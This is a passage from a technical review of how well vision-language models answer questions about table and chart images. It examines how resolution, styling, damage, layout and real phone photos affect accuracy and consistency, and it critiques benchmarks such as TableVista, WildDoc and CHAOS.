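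Some models are probably steadier than others because of how they divide images into tokens. A model that uses fewer tokens for a smaller image has less detail to work with. InternVL3-14B used about 1,600 visual tokens at every resolution, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B used an average of only 104 at 50 DPI. Qwen2.5-VL-32B transcribed 77.8% of those 50 DPI images perfectly, compared with 95.5% at 100 DPI.

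Having a model transcribe the text in an image before solving the problem does not reliably improve accuracy. When van Sprang and colleagues tested this in REST, GPT-5-mini gained about one point on each of four tests. InternVL3-2B rose from 53.1% to 64.6% on mathematics word problems but fell from 33.3% to 9.3% on systems of equations, even though it transcribed the equations perfectly when that was its only task.

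*VISTA-Bench* varied font size from 9 to 64 points at a fixed resolution of about 72 DPI, where one point is about one pixel. Accuracy was lowest with the smallest text and generally highest at 32 to 48 points. At 64 points, it levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because large text wraps onto many more lines.

The same benchmark then changed the width of the image and its side margins, one at a time. The usual setting was 800 pixels wide with margins of 60 pixels. Overall accuracy, in per cent, was:

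| Setting | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual setting | 52.3 | 50.2 |
| Width 512 | 50.5 | 52.1 |
| Width 1024 | 51.5 | 49.7 |
| Margins 20 | 52.6 | 49.3 |
| Margins 100 | 50.1 | 49.1 |

Narrowing the image lowered Qwen's score by 1.8 points but raised InternVL's by 1.9, so narrow images do not seem to be harder for models in general. Wider margins lowered both scores, but they also leave less room for text, which changes where the lines break. Shorter lines cannot fully explain the loss, because Qwen did slightly better on the 512-pixel image, which leaves 392 pixels for text, than on the wide-margin image, which leaves 600.

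Changes that most users would never notice can make a difference of about 2 points. In tables, the nearest equivalent is a narrow column that forces a label onto two lines. Wrapping may do more harm there than in a paragraph, because a reader has to see that both lines belong to the same row.

### Which features of a chart change the answer

The most detailed breakdown of style comes from a study of charts. Khanbayov and Kurban generated 1,050 datasets, each with a question, and charted every dataset in eight random styles. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-8B with greedy decoding. The models gave at least two different answers across the eight images for 59% to 73% of the datasets, depending on the model.

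Their comparison of image pairs from different plotting libraries (Matplotlib and Plotly) with pairs from the same library was one of 14 such comparisons, one for each feature of the charts:

| Feature of the chart | Extra disagreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plotting library | 0.102 | 0.084 to 0.120 |
| Bar labels | 0.043 | 0.025 to 0.060 |
| Bar orientation | 0.019 | 0.001 to 0.036 |
| Tick density | 0.009 | −0.008 to 0.026 |
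| Starting angle of a pie chart | 0.009 | −0.009 to 0.026 |
| Nine others | 0.007 or less | All include zero |

A value of 0.102 means that answers disagreed 10.2 percentage points more often when the library changed. That could happen if changing the library reversed the answer on one chart in ten and had no effect on the rest. It could also happen if the change shifted the chance of a correct answer by 32 percentage points on every chart, assuming each chart had only one possible wrong answer. Either effect would be substantial.

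The near-zero values for most other features are easier to misread. Because all the features varied at once, the extra disagreement is closer to a minimum for each feature's contribution, though Khanbayov and Kurban treat it as a maximum. Suppose that adding gridlines turns a right answer into a wrong one in small type, and a wrong answer into a right one in large type. If half the charts use each size, the model is right half the time with or without gridlines, so the measured effect is zero even though adding gridlines to any one chart would change the answer.

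These effects are unlikely to cancel perfectly, but they may well partly cancel. The results are therefore good evidence that the library has a large effect and weaker evidence that palettes, fonts and gridlines have none. A direct test would change one feature and keep the rest of the image the same.

Changing the plotting library can also change several features at once. Two libraries may place the ticks, choose the axis range or space the text differently, even when the requested style is the same. Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that changing the library is less purely cosmetic than changing a palette. They had too few charts with all eight images from one library to measure how much of the effect remained when the library stayed fixed.

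### From charts and written questions to tables

Some of the chart results have no close equivalent in tables. When a chart has no printed values, the reader has to estimate them from heights or positions against an axis, so changing the axis can change the estimate, whereas a table prints every value. Bar labels, if they show the values, let the reader read them instead of estimating. Turning the bars sideways is closer to swapping a table's rows and columns, which is a change of layout.

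The plotting library's effect is the most relevant to tables, because it suggests that the software drawing an image may matter more than the theme a user selects. TableVista hardly tests this, because a browser draws all four of its styles. The small differences it found between styles are evidence about the effect of themes, but they don't show what happens when the table comes from Excel itself or from a PDF.

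TABVERSE comes closer, since its HTML and Markdown images come from a browser and its LaTeX images from a PDF. Among the open models, Ministral scored 5.3 points lower on LaTeX images than on HTML images, while InternVL3.5-30B-A3B scored 2.1 points higher with the same prompts. These results suggest that the drawing software can affect some models' scores, but they don't establish a general effect like the one found for charts.

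The results for written questions probably carry over better to tables where they concern the legibility of characters. A digit drawn with too few pixels is as hard to read in a table as in a sentence, and it is harder to guess, because the surrounding words seldom reveal whether a cell contains 31 or 37. Handwriting fonts should cause errors for the same reason. The exact losses will differ, because most of the written questions were multiple choice and a model could sometimes recover from a misread word by choosing the most plausible option.

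None of these experiments changes only one visual feature of a table, such as its gridlines, row shading, number alignment or text height, and repeats the same question. Doing so would require drawing each table at a fixed text height in a browser, a spreadsheet program and LaTeX, then varying one feature at a time within each program. Sending every image more than once would separate the feature's effect from the variation in answers to an identical image.

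## Split, noisy and incomplete tables

Damage to a table image lowered accuracy somewhat more than a change of style did, with one exception. Yang and colleagues again asked for direct output on the four TableVista variants that speckle, warp, split or mask the Web image. The scores are in per cent, and the last column gives the average change in percentage points:

| Variant | What the image loses | GPT-5.4 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemma-4-31B | Change, 29 models |
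|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Nothing | 73.6 | 55.5 | 55.2 | |
| Noise | Sharp characters and level rows | 70.8 | 51.1 | 54.3 | −1.3 |
| Structural Noise | Clear gridlines, straight rows and columns | 70.4 | 54.4 | 53.3 | −1.3 |
| Partial | The unbroken line from a cell to its headers | 68.8 | 50.5 | 51.2 | −2.9 |
| Missing | The contents of some cells | 84.8 | 71.3 | 75.7 | +15.0 |

The three drops for GPT-5.4 are statistically significant. Even for the smallest, 2.8 points on Noise, McNemar's statistic is at least 4.2 no matter how the errors overlap. Some of the drops for open models are less certain. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 1.1 points on Structural Noise, which would be significant only if fewer than about 280 of the 3,000 answers changed between right and wrong.

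Partial was the hardest of the four transformations, or tied for hardest, for all 29 models. Yang and colleagues conclude that models tolerate low-level noise fairly well but lose track of position when the table is no longer continuous. This is plausible, but a table in pieces also takes more work for a person to read. They add that most open models scored below 50% on Partial, but this is weak support because 22 of the 27 were already below 50% on the Web images.

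### Heavier noise

The drops are small partly because the TableVista team adjusted the damage until people could answer from nearly every image. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Translation and Noise*, found a much larger drop for one of the same models. Their benchmark, MirageTVQA, pairs a clean image of each table with several noisy ones that combine effects such as skew, blur, JPEG compression, scan lines and shadows. The exact-match scores on the English questions, for which the main text gives no prompting mode, were:

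| Model | Clean | Noisy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 25.5% | 16.5% | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 23.2% | 20.4% | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.8% | 12.9% | 0.9 |

The abstract reports a drop of over 35% "for the best models", but the figure is relative and only the 72B model reached it. The main text doesn't describe any check that people could still read the noisy images. But illegible images would have hurt the other models too, so they don't explain why the largest model lost the most.

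TableVista provides some evidence of a weakness in that model. The model's score fell 4.4 points on Noise, the largest drop of the 29 models. The smaller 32B version lost 1.7 points with the same prompt and temperature, so a larger model is not always steadier, even within one family.

### Why masking cells raises accuracy

All 29 models scored higher on Missing, where part of the table is masked, than on Web, by between 4.0 and 20.5 points, even though hiding part of a table should make it harder to use. GPT-5.4 made 42% fewer errors on Missing than on Web.

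Yang and colleagues suggest that showing fewer numbers reduces clutter, which helps the model focus on the relevant cells. A rival explanation is that the masks give hints. Annotators made sure that each question could still be answered, so the cells needed to answer it always stay visible, while the masks sometimes hide wrong ones.

The branch table shows how the two explanations differ. The earlier question about it needs three figures: 36, 31 and 430. Either of these masks hides two cells and leaves enough to answer:

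| Mask | Hidden figures | 2025 orders still visible |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41 and 52, both branches' 2025 returns | 455 and 430 |
| Revealing | 455 and 41, North's 2025 orders and returns | 430 only |

Both masks leave less to read, but only the revealing one lets the model skip the comparison. A tester could apply both kinds of mask to many tables, hiding the same number of cells each time. If accuracy rises because there is less clutter, both kinds should help by about the same amount. If it rises because of hints, the revealing masks should help much more. Column widths would have to stay fixed, because empty columns might otherwise shrink and leave room for larger text.

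Another control uses tables in which every cell is equally relevant. Suppose a table has 100 cells and the tester writes one lookup question for each. Software hides 30 cells at random, and the model answers the questions about the other 70 from both the full and the masked table. The mask rules out 30 wrong cells, which raises the chance that a blind guess is correct only from 1% to 1.4%, so a gain of 5 points would need another cause. The model might read a sparser table better, or the mask might have hidden a neighbouring cell that the model would otherwise have picked by mistake. Comparing results for cells with hidden neighbours and cells with visible ones would help to distinguish these explanations.

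Neither control seems to have been run, but indirect evidence suggests that help finding the right cells can raise scores substantially. Jiang and colleagues connected two vision encoders to the same language model and tested them on FinQA's financial questions. The two systems scored 57.8% and 72.2% from the images alone, and 79.8% and 79.6% when the researchers also supplied the facts needed for each answer. The main text does not give the prompting mode. Supplying the facts is a much stronger hint than masking a few cells, so the experiment shows how a hint could produce gains of this size, not that one did so in TableVista.

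Both causes probably contribute. TableVista's masks remove clutter and wrong options together, and the published averages can't separate them.

A score on Missing measures how well a model answers after someone who knows the question has removed some of the cells that aren't needed to answer it. This is a poor guide to how the model handles lost data, because a torn page or badly cropped screenshot hides cells regardless of the question, sometimes including ones needed for the answer. A test of incomplete tables should include cases where a needed cell is missing and count "cannot tell" as the correct answer.

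*OptiSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries from table images, describes checks closer to this. One covers up to a third of the header row, regardless of the question. Two others estimate how much the model guesses by removing the image or replacing it with an image of a different table.

### Structural types

TableVista's structural types produced larger differences than its damage did, at least for the strongest model. With direct output on Web images, the scores in per cent were:

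| Model | Simple | Text-Mixed | Complex | Long | Multi-Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.0 | 86.7 | 81.7 | 68.9 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.3 | 58.3 | 59.7 | 52.1 | 53.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.3 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 54.4 | 52.3 |

GPT-5.4 did 8.7 points better on Complex tables (those with multi-level headers or merged cells) than on Simple ones (ordinary grids). Of the 29 models, 23 did better on Complex tables. Merged cells are unlikely to make a table easier to read, so a better explanation is that the types contain different questions. Yang and colleagues note that a simple layout can't make up for a question that requires a lot of reasoning.

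They also call multiple tables uniquely difficult "across the board". This holds for GPT-5.4, but Multi-Table was the lowest-scoring type, or tied for lowest, for only 12 of the 29 models.

Liu, Cao and colleagues, in *Multimodal Table Understanding with Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, measure structure on a continuous scale. If a table has L cells after merging and would have N cells without any merging, the ratio of merged cells is:

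R = 1 − L/N

The branch table has 20 grid positions. If "Branch" spans both header rows and each year spans two columns, 17 cells cover them, so R is 0.15. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL became less accurate as R and N rose, in answering WikiTableQuestions and in reconstructing HiTab tables as HTML.

They attribute this to poor perception of complicated layouts. The reconstruction results support that explanation better than the answers do, because reconstructing a table doesn't require comparing or calculating values. But large tables also have more cells to get wrong, and their text may become smaller when software shrinks the image. This comparison, like the one between TableVista's types, also uses different tables.

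#### Structure combined with damage

Damaging an image may hurt models' performance more on complicated tables than on simple ones. TableVista's abstract says that models struggle when a table has a complex structure and the question is shown inside the image, but the paper gives no scores for that combination. It breaks down scores by structural type only for undamaged Web images, and gives only averages over all types for the other nine variants. Liu and colleagues add no visual damage, so their results can't show whether it matters more for complicated tables either.

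The averages don't show how losses are distributed across structural types. GPT-5.4 lost 4.8 points on Partial, a net loss of 144 correct answers. It could have lost 4.8 points on every structural type, or 10.3 points on the 1,400 questions about long and multiple tables and nothing on the rest.

The missing comparison would be easy to make. The data file that Yang and colleagues released gives each question's structural type and links the question to all ten images, so anyone who runs a model on them can compare the drop across types. The estimates would be less precise because each type has fewer questions than the full set. If correctness changed on a fifth of the 300 Simple questions, the 95% interval for the drop would extend about 5 points either side, which is wider than the effect.

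### Reordered and transposed tables

Most of the evidence on reordering a table's rows and columns comes from tests of models that read tables as text. In *FREB-TQA* (2024), almost every system became less accurate on lookup questions when the researchers shuffled the table, and shuffling columns reduced accuracy more than shuffling rows. The position of the row with the answer also had a large effect on accuracy.

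*Rethinking Tabular Data Understanding with Large Language Models* (2023) found that transposing a table, which turns its rows into columns, lowered GPT-3.5's performance more than shuffling the rows did, especially when the model answered by running Python code. *The Power of Order* searched for the most damaging orderings and found that they lowered performance across several datasets and model families. This result shows how bad the worst case can be, but not how often an ordinary reordering changes a model's answer.

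A recent experiment helps explain these failures. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) wrote out tables of 256 cells either row by row or column by column. The column version put each header beside its values. Three models had to find a row by its value in one column and return its value in another. They scored 42 to 54 percentage points higher with the row version on tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, and 35 to 59 points higher with the column version on tables with 4 rows and 64 columns.

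The type of error depended on whether the table was written out row by row or column by column. Writing it row by row keeps the cells of each row together but separates those of each column, and the models tended to find the right row but take a value from the wrong column. When the table was written column by column, they tended to find the right column but take a value from the wrong row.

An image keeps each cell beside the rest of its row and in line with the rest of its column, so reordering might do less harm in an image. But the language model still receives the visual tokens as a sequence, and *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), a survey, says that using images does not effectively solve the problem of row and column order.

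No published test seems to shuffle or transpose table images and report how often a model's answer changes. *OptiSQL* renders transposed tables as images, but only as optional extra training data. *RealHiTBench* repeats the same question after swapping parts of a table, but reports only average scores.

*Table as a Modality for Large Language Models* (2025) used a suitable score, the share of answers that stayed the same after a random shuffle of rows and columns. A system with a separate encoder for table structure was more consistent than one given the table as plain text.

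In an image test, the tester would also have to make both the original and transposed images small enough to avoid resizing. Otherwise, a changed answer might be due to the size of the text rather than the order of the cells. Suppose each cell is 60 pixels wide and 30 high. A table of 64 rows and 4 columns is 1,920 pixels tall, which fits within the 2,576-pixel limit for newer Claude models. The transposed table is 3,840 pixels wide, so the service would shrink the text to about two thirds of its original height.

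### Setting the severity of damage

TableVista uses one range of damage for each variant, so it can't show how quickly accuracy falls as an image gets worse. Table tests could adapt the design of *CHAOS*, a chart benchmark by Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025). It includes ten types of visual damage, such as blur, warping, fading and speckle, each at ten levels. The researchers then asked 42 people to answer a question from a damaged chart, starting at the worst level and moving to a milder one whenever they couldn't interpret it.

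The results set three levels for each type of damage:

- **Easy** is the most severe level by which at least 90% of participants had answered correctly.
- **Middle** is the level at which the largest number of people succeeded.
- **Hard** is the most severe level at which anyone succeeded.

Moured and colleagues measured the accuracy of three models on a standard set of chart questions, accepting numbers within 5% of the correct value. Their description of the setup doesn't specify the prompting mode, and all three models are now old.

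| Model | Clean | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.8 | 85.5 | 75.2 | 49.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | 85.1 | 81.0 | 67.8 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 69.9 | 62.4 | 45.5 |

The 2 to 4 point losses at the easy level are similar to many of the losses on TableVista's Noise images. At the hard level, the models lost between 27 and 46 points. TableVista's small drops may therefore reflect mild damage, and they are little guide to how well models read a badly degraded scan.

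The human study has a flaw that table tests should avoid. Its 90% threshold appears to count only people who eventually answered correctly, not all 42 participants. For warping, 34 people answered correctly at some level, and 32 of them had done so by the "easy" level. That is 94% of the 34 but only 76% of all participants. For fading, only six people answered correctly at any level, so 36 of the 42 failed at the "easy" level. Each type of damage was also tested with only one chart and one question, so a difficult question could make the damage look worse than it was.

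A version for tables should use many questions for each type of damage and calculate the threshold from all participants. A damaged table would then count as a variant of the original only if nearly everyone could still read it. At a level of damage where one person in 42 succeeds, a model that changes its answer is no less reliable than a careful reader.

The paper's robustness score is less useful than its levels. For clean accuracy A and damaged accuracy Aₓ, both between 0 and 1, it averages this quantity over the three levels:

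1 − (1 − Aₓ) / [(Aₓ/A)² + 1/A]

A model that stays at 60% accuracy gets a robustness score of 0.85, although Moured and colleagues state that a model whose accuracy doesn't fall gets a perfect 1. A model that falls from 100% to 80% gets 0.88. High accuracy raises the score so much that the model that got worse appears more robust. Reporting accuracy and the all-correct rate at each level would avoid this.

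## Screenshots and phone photos

A photo of a table can differ from a clean image of it in three ways. The question may be part of the picture, the camera may add blur, tilt or moiré, and the paper may be bent or badly lit. Each test covers a different combination:

| Comparison | Question moves into the image | Camera effects | Paper bent or badly lit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TableVista, Web to Screenshot | Yes | No | No |
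| TableVista, Screenshot to Photo | No, it is already there | Simulated | No |
| WildDoc, original to photo | No | Real | Yes, in many photos |

When someone photographs an invoice and types a question about it, the image may show creased paper as well as the effects of the camera, but the model receives the question as text. A student's photo of a worksheet may combine all three changes, because the question is also in the image.

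### The question inside the image

Yang and colleagues again asked for direct output, and only the Web images came with a typed question. The scores are in per cent:

| Model | Web | Screenshot | Photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.6 | 69.4 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.8 | 42.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.5 | 57.4 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.4 | 55.1 | 53.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 55.2 | 42.2 | 44.2 |
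| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 45.9 | 29.4 | 20.7 |
| Average of 29 models | 40.1 | 35.7 | 34.2 |

Moving the question into the image lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on average, but the effect depended heavily on the model family. Six models improved, all from the Qwen family. All five Gemma models got worse, by 3.3 to 16.5 points. The 13-point fall for Gemma-4-31B and the 4.7-point rise for Qwen3.5-27B are too large to be due to chance, regardless of how many questions each model got wrong with both images.

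Yang and colleagues conclude that weaker models struggle to read a question and a table from the same picture. The oldest models fit this description. LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B, for example, fell from 16.5% to 2.9%. Gemma-4-31B fits it less well, because it had the second-highest score of the open models on Web images. It nearly matched Qwen2.5-VL-72B there but scored 15 points below it on screenshots.

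Gemma's drop has at least two possible causes. The model may misread the question, or the added text may take up space in the image and leave fewer visual tokens for the table. A tester could distinguish them by typing the question as well as showing it in the screenshot. Accuracy should recover if the model was misreading the question, and stay low if the table had become harder to read.

The rise in the Qwen scores is harder to explain. The two conditions also use different instructions. In the Screenshot condition, the model is instructed to read the question from the image, and this wording may suit some models better than others. The Screenshot scores have little relevance to users who type their questions.

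### Simulated camera effects

Adding simulated camera effects to the Screenshot images lowered accuracy for 24 of the 29 models, but only by 1.5 points on average. GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points, which would be statistically significant if fewer than about 1,030 of its 3,000 answers changed between right and wrong. Gemma-4-26B-A4B lost 8.7 points, the most of any model, and that drop is significant no matter how many answers changed.

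Gemma-4-31B scored 11 points lower on Photo than on Web because the question was moved into the image. That change lowered its score by 13 points, and adding the camera effects raised it by 2. Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.1 points higher on photos than on clean images, but the camera effects alone lowered its score by 1.6 points.

These results apply only to direct output, since Yang and colleagues do not report chain-of-thought scores for each variant.

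### Printed tables and real cameras

Wang and colleagues built WildDoc from more than 12,000 real photographs, taken with a wide range of devices. They took documents from the benchmarks DocVQA (scanned documents), ChartQA (charts) and TableVQA-Bench. They printed each document at high resolution, trimmed it, and had people photograph it four times in different preset conditions.

The conditions vary five factors:

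- **Environment:** indoors or outdoors.
- **Illumination:** bright light, darkness, or a flashlight switched on or off.
- **View:** from above, below, the left, the right and other angles.
- **Distortion:** creases, wrinkles and bends in the paper.
- **Effect:** shadows, overexposure, blur and similar flaws.

Inspectors then reviewed the photos in two rounds. They first checked that each photo followed its preset conditions and showed the whole document, then read it alongside its questions to confirm that it still contained the answers. Photographers retook any photo that failed.

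The photos are much worse than the originals by technical measures. Software that rates image quality from 0 to 4 gave the DocVQA originals an average of 3.40 and the photos 1.57. On 100 documents, a conventional text-recognition program read lines 20.2% less accurately from the photos.

People answered 1,000 randomly chosen DocVQA questions almost as accurately from the photos (97.2%) as from the originals (98.1%). Wang and colleagues infer that the models' much larger losses come from limits in the models, not from information missing in the photos. The evidence supports this well for scanned documents. It is probably also true for tables, because inspectors checked the table photos against their questions too, but the human accuracy test did not include tables.

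The 2025 results on tables are now mainly of historical interest. The paper does not specify the prompting mode. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Original images | Photos | All-correct rate, four photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.2 | 64.8 | 40.4 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 82.6 | 64.6 | 41.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.1 | 45.1 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.0 | 67.3 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 54.4 | 27.0 |

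GPT-4o correctly answered about three quarters of the questions from the original images and just over half from the photos. It answered only 27% of the questions correctly on all four photos. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao-1.5-pro were half a percentage point apart on the originals and almost 20 points apart on the photos, so their scores on the originals did not predict the gap.

### Newer models on the same photos

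Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DocIntent*, tested newer models on WildDoc as a baseline for their own image-restoration system. The last column gives the share of table questions that each model must have answered correctly from some photos and incorrectly from others, calculated from the average and the all-correct rate. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Accuracy on photos | All-correct rate | Right on some photos only |
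|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5 | 78.8 | 14 to 21 |
| Doubao-2.0-Pro | 84.6 | 65.6 | 25 to 34 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 81.5 | 59.6 | 29 to 40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.1 | 45.2 | 35 to 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.2 | 33.6 | 41 to 66 |
| GPT-4o | 59.6 | 30.8 | 38 to 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.1 | 21.6 | 50 to 78 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was more accurate on photographed tables than any model in the 2025 test was on the clean originals. It still got 21.2% of the questions wrong on at least one photo. It answered at least two thirds of those correctly from another photo of the same table, so its answer depended on the photo for at least one question in seven. For most of its failures, a second photo could have produced the right answer, but the user would not have known which answer to trust.

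GPT-5.2 was unstable on at least 41% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on at least half. Sonnet 4.6 had a higher average accuracy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 2025 (59.1% vs. 45.1%) but a lower all-correct rate (21.6% vs. 26.5%). So a model can become more accurate on photographs overall without becoming more reliable on any one table.

#### Sample size and settings

GPT-4o appears in both years' tests. In the second, its accuracy was 5.2 points higher and its all-correct rate was 3.8 points higher. The second team used its own prompts and probably a smaller sample, so differences of this size between the two years are not good evidence of progress.

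Huang and colleagues do not state how many questions they used. Nearly all of the newly tested models' all-correct rates are multiples of 0.4, which would fit 250 questions, or 1,000 photos, per document type. With 250 questions, the 95% margin of error on an all-correct rate would be about 5 to 6 points. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 is far larger, but the 6-point gap between Doubao-2.0-Pro and Qwen3.5-Plus could be due to the choice of questions.

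The team also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-9B three times. On tables, the standard deviation of the all-correct rate was 0.4 points for Gemini and 0.2 for Qwen. Some of the other reported deviations are only 0.1, smaller than a single changed answer would produce in a set of 250, so the estimate of 250 is uncertain. The totals were stable across runs, but the deviations do not measure how often individual answers changed.

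For these baseline scores, Huang and colleagues prompted the models to answer first, then give a confidence level and, optionally, a brief explanation, so any visible explanation came too late to improve the answer. They set the temperature to zero and left most other settings at their defaults, but they don't say whether the models reasoned internally before answering. Defaults differ between vendors, so some models may have reasoned at length while others answered at once. Chain of thought raised scores substantially on TableVista, so this difference could account for part of the gap between models.

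Image size may also have affected the ranking. The team shrank every photo to at most 2,048 pixels on its longest side. Under the limits Anthropic publishes for its older models, the service would have shrunk a typical photo again for Claude Sonnet 4.6, to less than half the area of the team's version, so the model's low score may partly reflect smaller text.

The newer test includes no clean versions of the tables, so it can't be used to measure how much photographing them lowers accuracy. Gemini might make some of the same errors on the originals. The closest evidence is from DocVQA, scored with a measure that gives partial credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.6 on clean documents and 92.8 on photographed ones, while Qwen3.5-9B fell from 95.3 to 82.5. The clean and photographed sets may contain different questions, but photographs seem to lower the stronger model's score much less.

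### Do simulated photos understate the problem?

TableVista and the original WildDoc both tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B. TableVista's simulated camera effects lowered the model's score by 3.4 points, from 57.4% to 54.0%. WildDoc's real photographs of tables lowered it by 18.4 points, from 83.2% to 64.8%. The model started with a higher score in WildDoc, but its loss there was also larger relative to the starting score, at 22% compared with 6% in TableVista.

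Wang and colleagues' breakdown by condition suggests a reason. They report these drops, in percentage points, for WildDoc as a whole, not for tables alone:

| Condition | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a screen | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Angled view | 17.6 | 28.3 |
| Creases | 19.2 | 33.8 |
| Bends | 20.9 | 34.7 |
| Wrinkles | 21.1 | 34.1 |

Screen photos, which often contain moiré, reduced accuracy by far the least. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of training data and image-processing research devoted to moiré. GPT-4o lost almost four times as much accuracy on photos of bent and wrinkled paper as on screen photos. TableVista's simulation has moiré and perspective distortion but no folds or wrinkles, so it probably understates how much accuracy models lose on photos of handled paper.

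That conclusion is an inference, because the two benchmarks use different tables and questions. A single WildDoc photo can also have several flaws at once, so the benchmark's figures do not isolate the effect of a wrinkle. A proper test would be to print TableVista's Screenshot images, crease the paper, photograph it, and compare the answers with those for the simulated photos.

#### Matched pages in transcription tests

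Tests of document parsing, in which a model transcribes a page into structured text, make a more direct comparison. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, a set of 1,475 pages, each with a clean, a digitally damaged and a "real" version. The digital damage imitates problems such as ageing, photocopying and poor lighting. The real versions are phone photos of prints, photocopies and screens, along with screenshots compressed by social media. The overall score, out of 100, averages the accuracy of text, formulas and tables.

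Across 58 models, scores fell by 3.34 points on the simulated damage and 11.61 on the real versions. General vision-language models showed a similar gap, losing 1.84 and 9.30 points. Qwen3-VL-8B lost only 0.4 points on the simulated damage but 9.7 on the real versions, so a model that does well on a simulation can still do poorly on a photo.

This supports the suspicion about TableVista, with two reservations. Transcribing a page differs from answering a question, since a mistake in an irrelevant cell lowers a transcription score but not the accuracy of the answer. Also, nobody matched the simulated and real damage for severity, so the result shows only that this particular simulation was milder than the real damage.

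The severity of the distortion seems to matter more than whether a photo is real. Two teams photographed pages from the same collection, OmniDocBench, and got very different results for the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B. In *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) folded, bent and crumpled printed pages, photographed them in varied light, and also photographed pages on screens. The model's score for reproducing tables fell from 86.2 to 68.3 on their benchmark, Wild-OmniDocBench. *Real5-OmniDocBench* also used warped paper, poor light and screens, but the model scored between 83.4 and 86.1 on tables in all five of its conditions.

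The model and source documents were the same, so the difference must come mainly from the photographs and how the teams prepared and processed them. Any figure for "accuracy on phone photos" therefore depends on how roughly the testers treated the paper, which few benchmarks measure.

*Real5-OmniDocBench* also suggests that screen photos are not easy for every model. GPT-5.2's overall transcription score fell from 84.4 on scans to 76.3 on warped paper and 76.8 on photos of screens, while Gemini 3 Pro scored between 88.9 and 89.5 in every condition. The severity of moiré's effect may depend on the model, and WildDoc's breakdown covers only two models, both now old.

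#### Models released since mid-2026

Transcription tests also give some indication of how newer models cope. On PureDocBench, these general models lost the following number of points relative to clean pages:

| Model | Clean score | Loss on real versions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.0 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.0 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.5 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 4.2 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score on the real versions, although five models beat it on clean pages. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.9 points higher on the real versions than on the clean ones. Photographing a page is unlikely to make it easier to read, so the model may have lost points on the clean pages because of how it formatted its transcriptions.

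Specialized transcription software is improving quickly too. *TeleOCR* (2026) reports a score of 88.5 on Wild-OmniDocBench, slightly ahead of the 87.9 in the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026). The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the system's loss from clean to real pages on PureDocBench fell from 15.0 points to 7.8 between two versions. But a system that does well on one set of photos does not always do well on another. TeleOCR lost 18.1 points on PureDocBench's real pages, more than most other systems.

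*CC-OCR v2* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in a broader test with 7,093 samples. The researchers labelled each sample with details such as imaging method and lighting, then used statistical adjustments to estimate each factor's effect. These estimates can show which conditions tend to accompany errors, but not whether a model would answer differently if given a second photo of the same table.

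### Restoring the image before answering

If damage to the image causes the errors, repairing the image should reduce them. Huang and colleagues gave the models tools to sharpen blurred text, flatten warped pages, remove shadows and moiré, correct the lighting, and rotate the picture. Their system, DocIntent, works as a loop:

1. The model looks at the photo and the question and decides whether it can read what it needs. If it can, it answers.
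2. Otherwise, it names the flaw that most hinders the answer and runs the matching tool.
3. The model compares the images from before and after. If the relevant part has become harder to read, it restores the previous image and stops using that tool.
4. It returns to the first step, up to a limit of ten rounds.

The same model makes every decision, without additional training. The results on tables, in per cent, were:

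| Model | Accuracy, before → after | All-correct rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5 → 91.2 | 78.8 → 84.8 |
| Doubao-2.0-Pro | 84.6 → 84.9 | 65.6 → 66.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.6 → 86.3 | 49.2 → 58.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.1 → 75.7 | 45.2 → 48.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.2 → 69.4 | 33.6 → 41.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.1 → 70.3 | 21.6 → 36.4 |

All the models improved after restoration, though Doubao-2.0-Pro barely did. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of questions with both right and wrong answers fell to between 9% and 15%. GPT-5.2 still failed on at least one photo for 58% of the questions.

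#### Why using every tool makes things worse

The team also tried running the five repair tools on every photo in a fixed order, leaving out rotation. The next table compares this with other strategies on the same table questions. Each cell shows accuracy and then the all-correct rate, in per cent:

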